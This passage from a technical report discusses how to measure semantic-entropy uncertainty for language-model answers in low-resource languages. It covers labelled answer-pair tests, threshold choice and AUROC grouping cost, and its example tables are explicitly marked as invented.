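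Nguyen and colleagues developed this method because newer language models write longer answers. On their English questions, answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3 for LLaMA 2 7B. Longer answers fell into more groups, and once nearly every answer has its own group, the discrete score is close to log N for every question. A classifier that misses most entailments in a language it handles poorly causes the same problem even with short answers. A graded score would still differ between questions in that case, so it might keep some signal, but this is a prediction.

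Raw scores would still shift from one language to another. With τ = 1, ten equivalent answers score −3.30 if every similarity is 1. If a classifier gives different wordings in an unfamiliar language a similarity of only 0.3, the same ten answers score −2.70. Ten unrelated answers with similarities of 0 to one another score −2.46. The range between equivalent and unrelated answers would shrink from 0.84 to 0.24, and the threshold for abstaining would have to change.

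The results for SNNE in English conflict. Nguyen and colleagues found that it beat semantic entropy and other methods on question answering, summarisation and translation. McCabe and colleagues ranked ten uncertainty methods on English questions and placed it sixth. They also point out that Kernel Language Entropy and SNNE have more settings to choose and are harder to interpret. Those extra settings are hard to tune properly for a language with little labelled data.

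### Translating the answers first

One could also translate all the answers into English and group them with an English entailment model. Translation can change an answer's meaning, give one name two English spellings, or turn two different names into the same one. *Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Linguistic-Integrated Reliability Audit* (2026), which compares translating pupils' answers with embedding them in the original language, cites evidence of measurable shifts in meaning from translation. The method is a reasonable candidate where good translation exists, but translation errors would count as grouping errors in any test.

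### Testing the candidates on pairs of answers

Two kinds of labelled pairs are enough to compare all the methods that link answers. The pairs should come from the language model and kind of questions one will use.

1. Ask the model several hundred questions in the target language and sample ten answers to each.
2. Draw pairs of answers to the same question, preferably one pair per question. Leave out identical strings, because every reasonable method links those.
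3. Have native speakers decide whether the two answers give the same fact, without seeing the verdict of any method. Have two people label some of the same pairs to see how often they disagree.
4. Run every candidate on both kinds of pairs. The shares that it links are its link rate and its false-link rate.

The different-meaning pairs must answer the same question, such as two towns that the model gave when asked for the same capital. Pairs from unrelated questions are too easy, because an encoder that only recognises topics would do well on them. Yeom and colleagues finished their human ratings before comparing them with any automatic label, which is a sensible precaution here too.

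Testing a method on 200 same-meaning pairs still gives an imprecise estimate of how often it will keep ten equivalent answers in one group. Suppose it links 170 of the 200 pairs, a rate of 85% with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%. If links are independent, the probability that ten equivalent but differently worded answers stay in one group is the ninth power of the link rate. That is 23% at the measured rate, and 13% to 36% over the interval.

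Estimating the false-link rate takes more pairs because false links are rarer and there are more chances for them. If a method links 8 of 400 different-meaning pairs, the false-link rate is 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 3.9%. Across that interval, ten different answers all stay apart in 17% to 63% of cases. Even zero false links in 200 pairs is compatible with a true rate of 1.5%, at which ten different answers all stay apart only about half the time.

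#### Setting the threshold

Embeddings and entailment probabilities both need a threshold, which can be chosen using the labelled pairs. A lower threshold links more pairs that share a meaning, but also more pairs that don't. The rates in this table are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them under the same assumptions as before.

| Threshold | Link rate | False-link rate | Ten equivalent answers stay together | Ten different answers stay apart |
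|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 97% | 12% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 4% | 47% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 1% | 23% | 64% |

No row in the table does well on both false certainty and false alarms, so the best threshold depends on which mistake is worse and on how often the model's answers all agree. If users act on answers without checking them, false certainty is worse, which favours a high threshold. If a person reviews every uncertain answer, too many false alarms waste the reviewer's time. The choice also depends on the grouping rule, because linking answers into connected sets makes false links more harmful than missed ones. One can try both rules on the same pairs without extra labelling.

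It is best to set the threshold on half the pairs and measure the rates on the other half. Otherwise the rates will look better than they are, especially if many thresholds are tried. The same applies to the wording of a judge's prompt.

### Measuring what the grouping costs

Pair tests can rule out poor methods, but they don't show how much the remaining errors matter. For that, native speakers have to group whole samples. They sort the ten answers to each question by meaning, and one computes semantic entropy from their groups as well as from the automatic ones. The answers, the formula and the labels for right and wrong are the same both times. The difference in AUROC is therefore due to the grouping alone:

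grouping cost = AUROC with human groups − AUROC with automatic groups

Running the same test in English helps to explain a gap between languages. The figures in this table are invented.

| | English | New language |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with automatic groups | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| AUROC with human groups | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Grouping cost | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Semantic entropy does 12 points worse in the new language than in English. The entailment model's grouping accounts for 4 of those points, and the other 8 remain when people group the answers. In this case, a better entailment model could recover about a third of the gap. The rest would have to come from the answering model, which might, for instance, repeat the same wrong answer in every sample.

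People should also mark which answers are right, since a string match marks many correct answers wrong when their spelling differs from the reference. This adds little work, because a speaker who has sorted the answers into groups can mark each group once. Speakers will disagree about some groups, so two people should sort part of the sample separately. If their groupings give AUROCs that differ by 2 points, a 2-point AUROC loss from automatic grouping is no larger than the difference between two people.

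The number of questions matters more than the number of answers. With 200 questions, half answered wrongly, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 7 points. The estimated difference in AUROC between the two groupings is more precise, because both use the same answers. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the margin for the difference is about 5 points, barely small enough to detect the 6-point drop in the table. With 800 questions, it would be about 2 points. McCabe and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of their AUROCs with DeLong's method, which has a version for paired scores that gives the margin for the difference directly.

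The grouping cost can also be negative, because an automatic method that over-splits garbled wrong answers may get a higher AUROC than the human groups do. So one should also compare the automatic and human entropies on each question. The method is over-splitting if its entropy is far too high on questions where the answers all share one meaning, even when the AUROC looks good. It is over-merging if its entropy is near 0 where people found several meanings.
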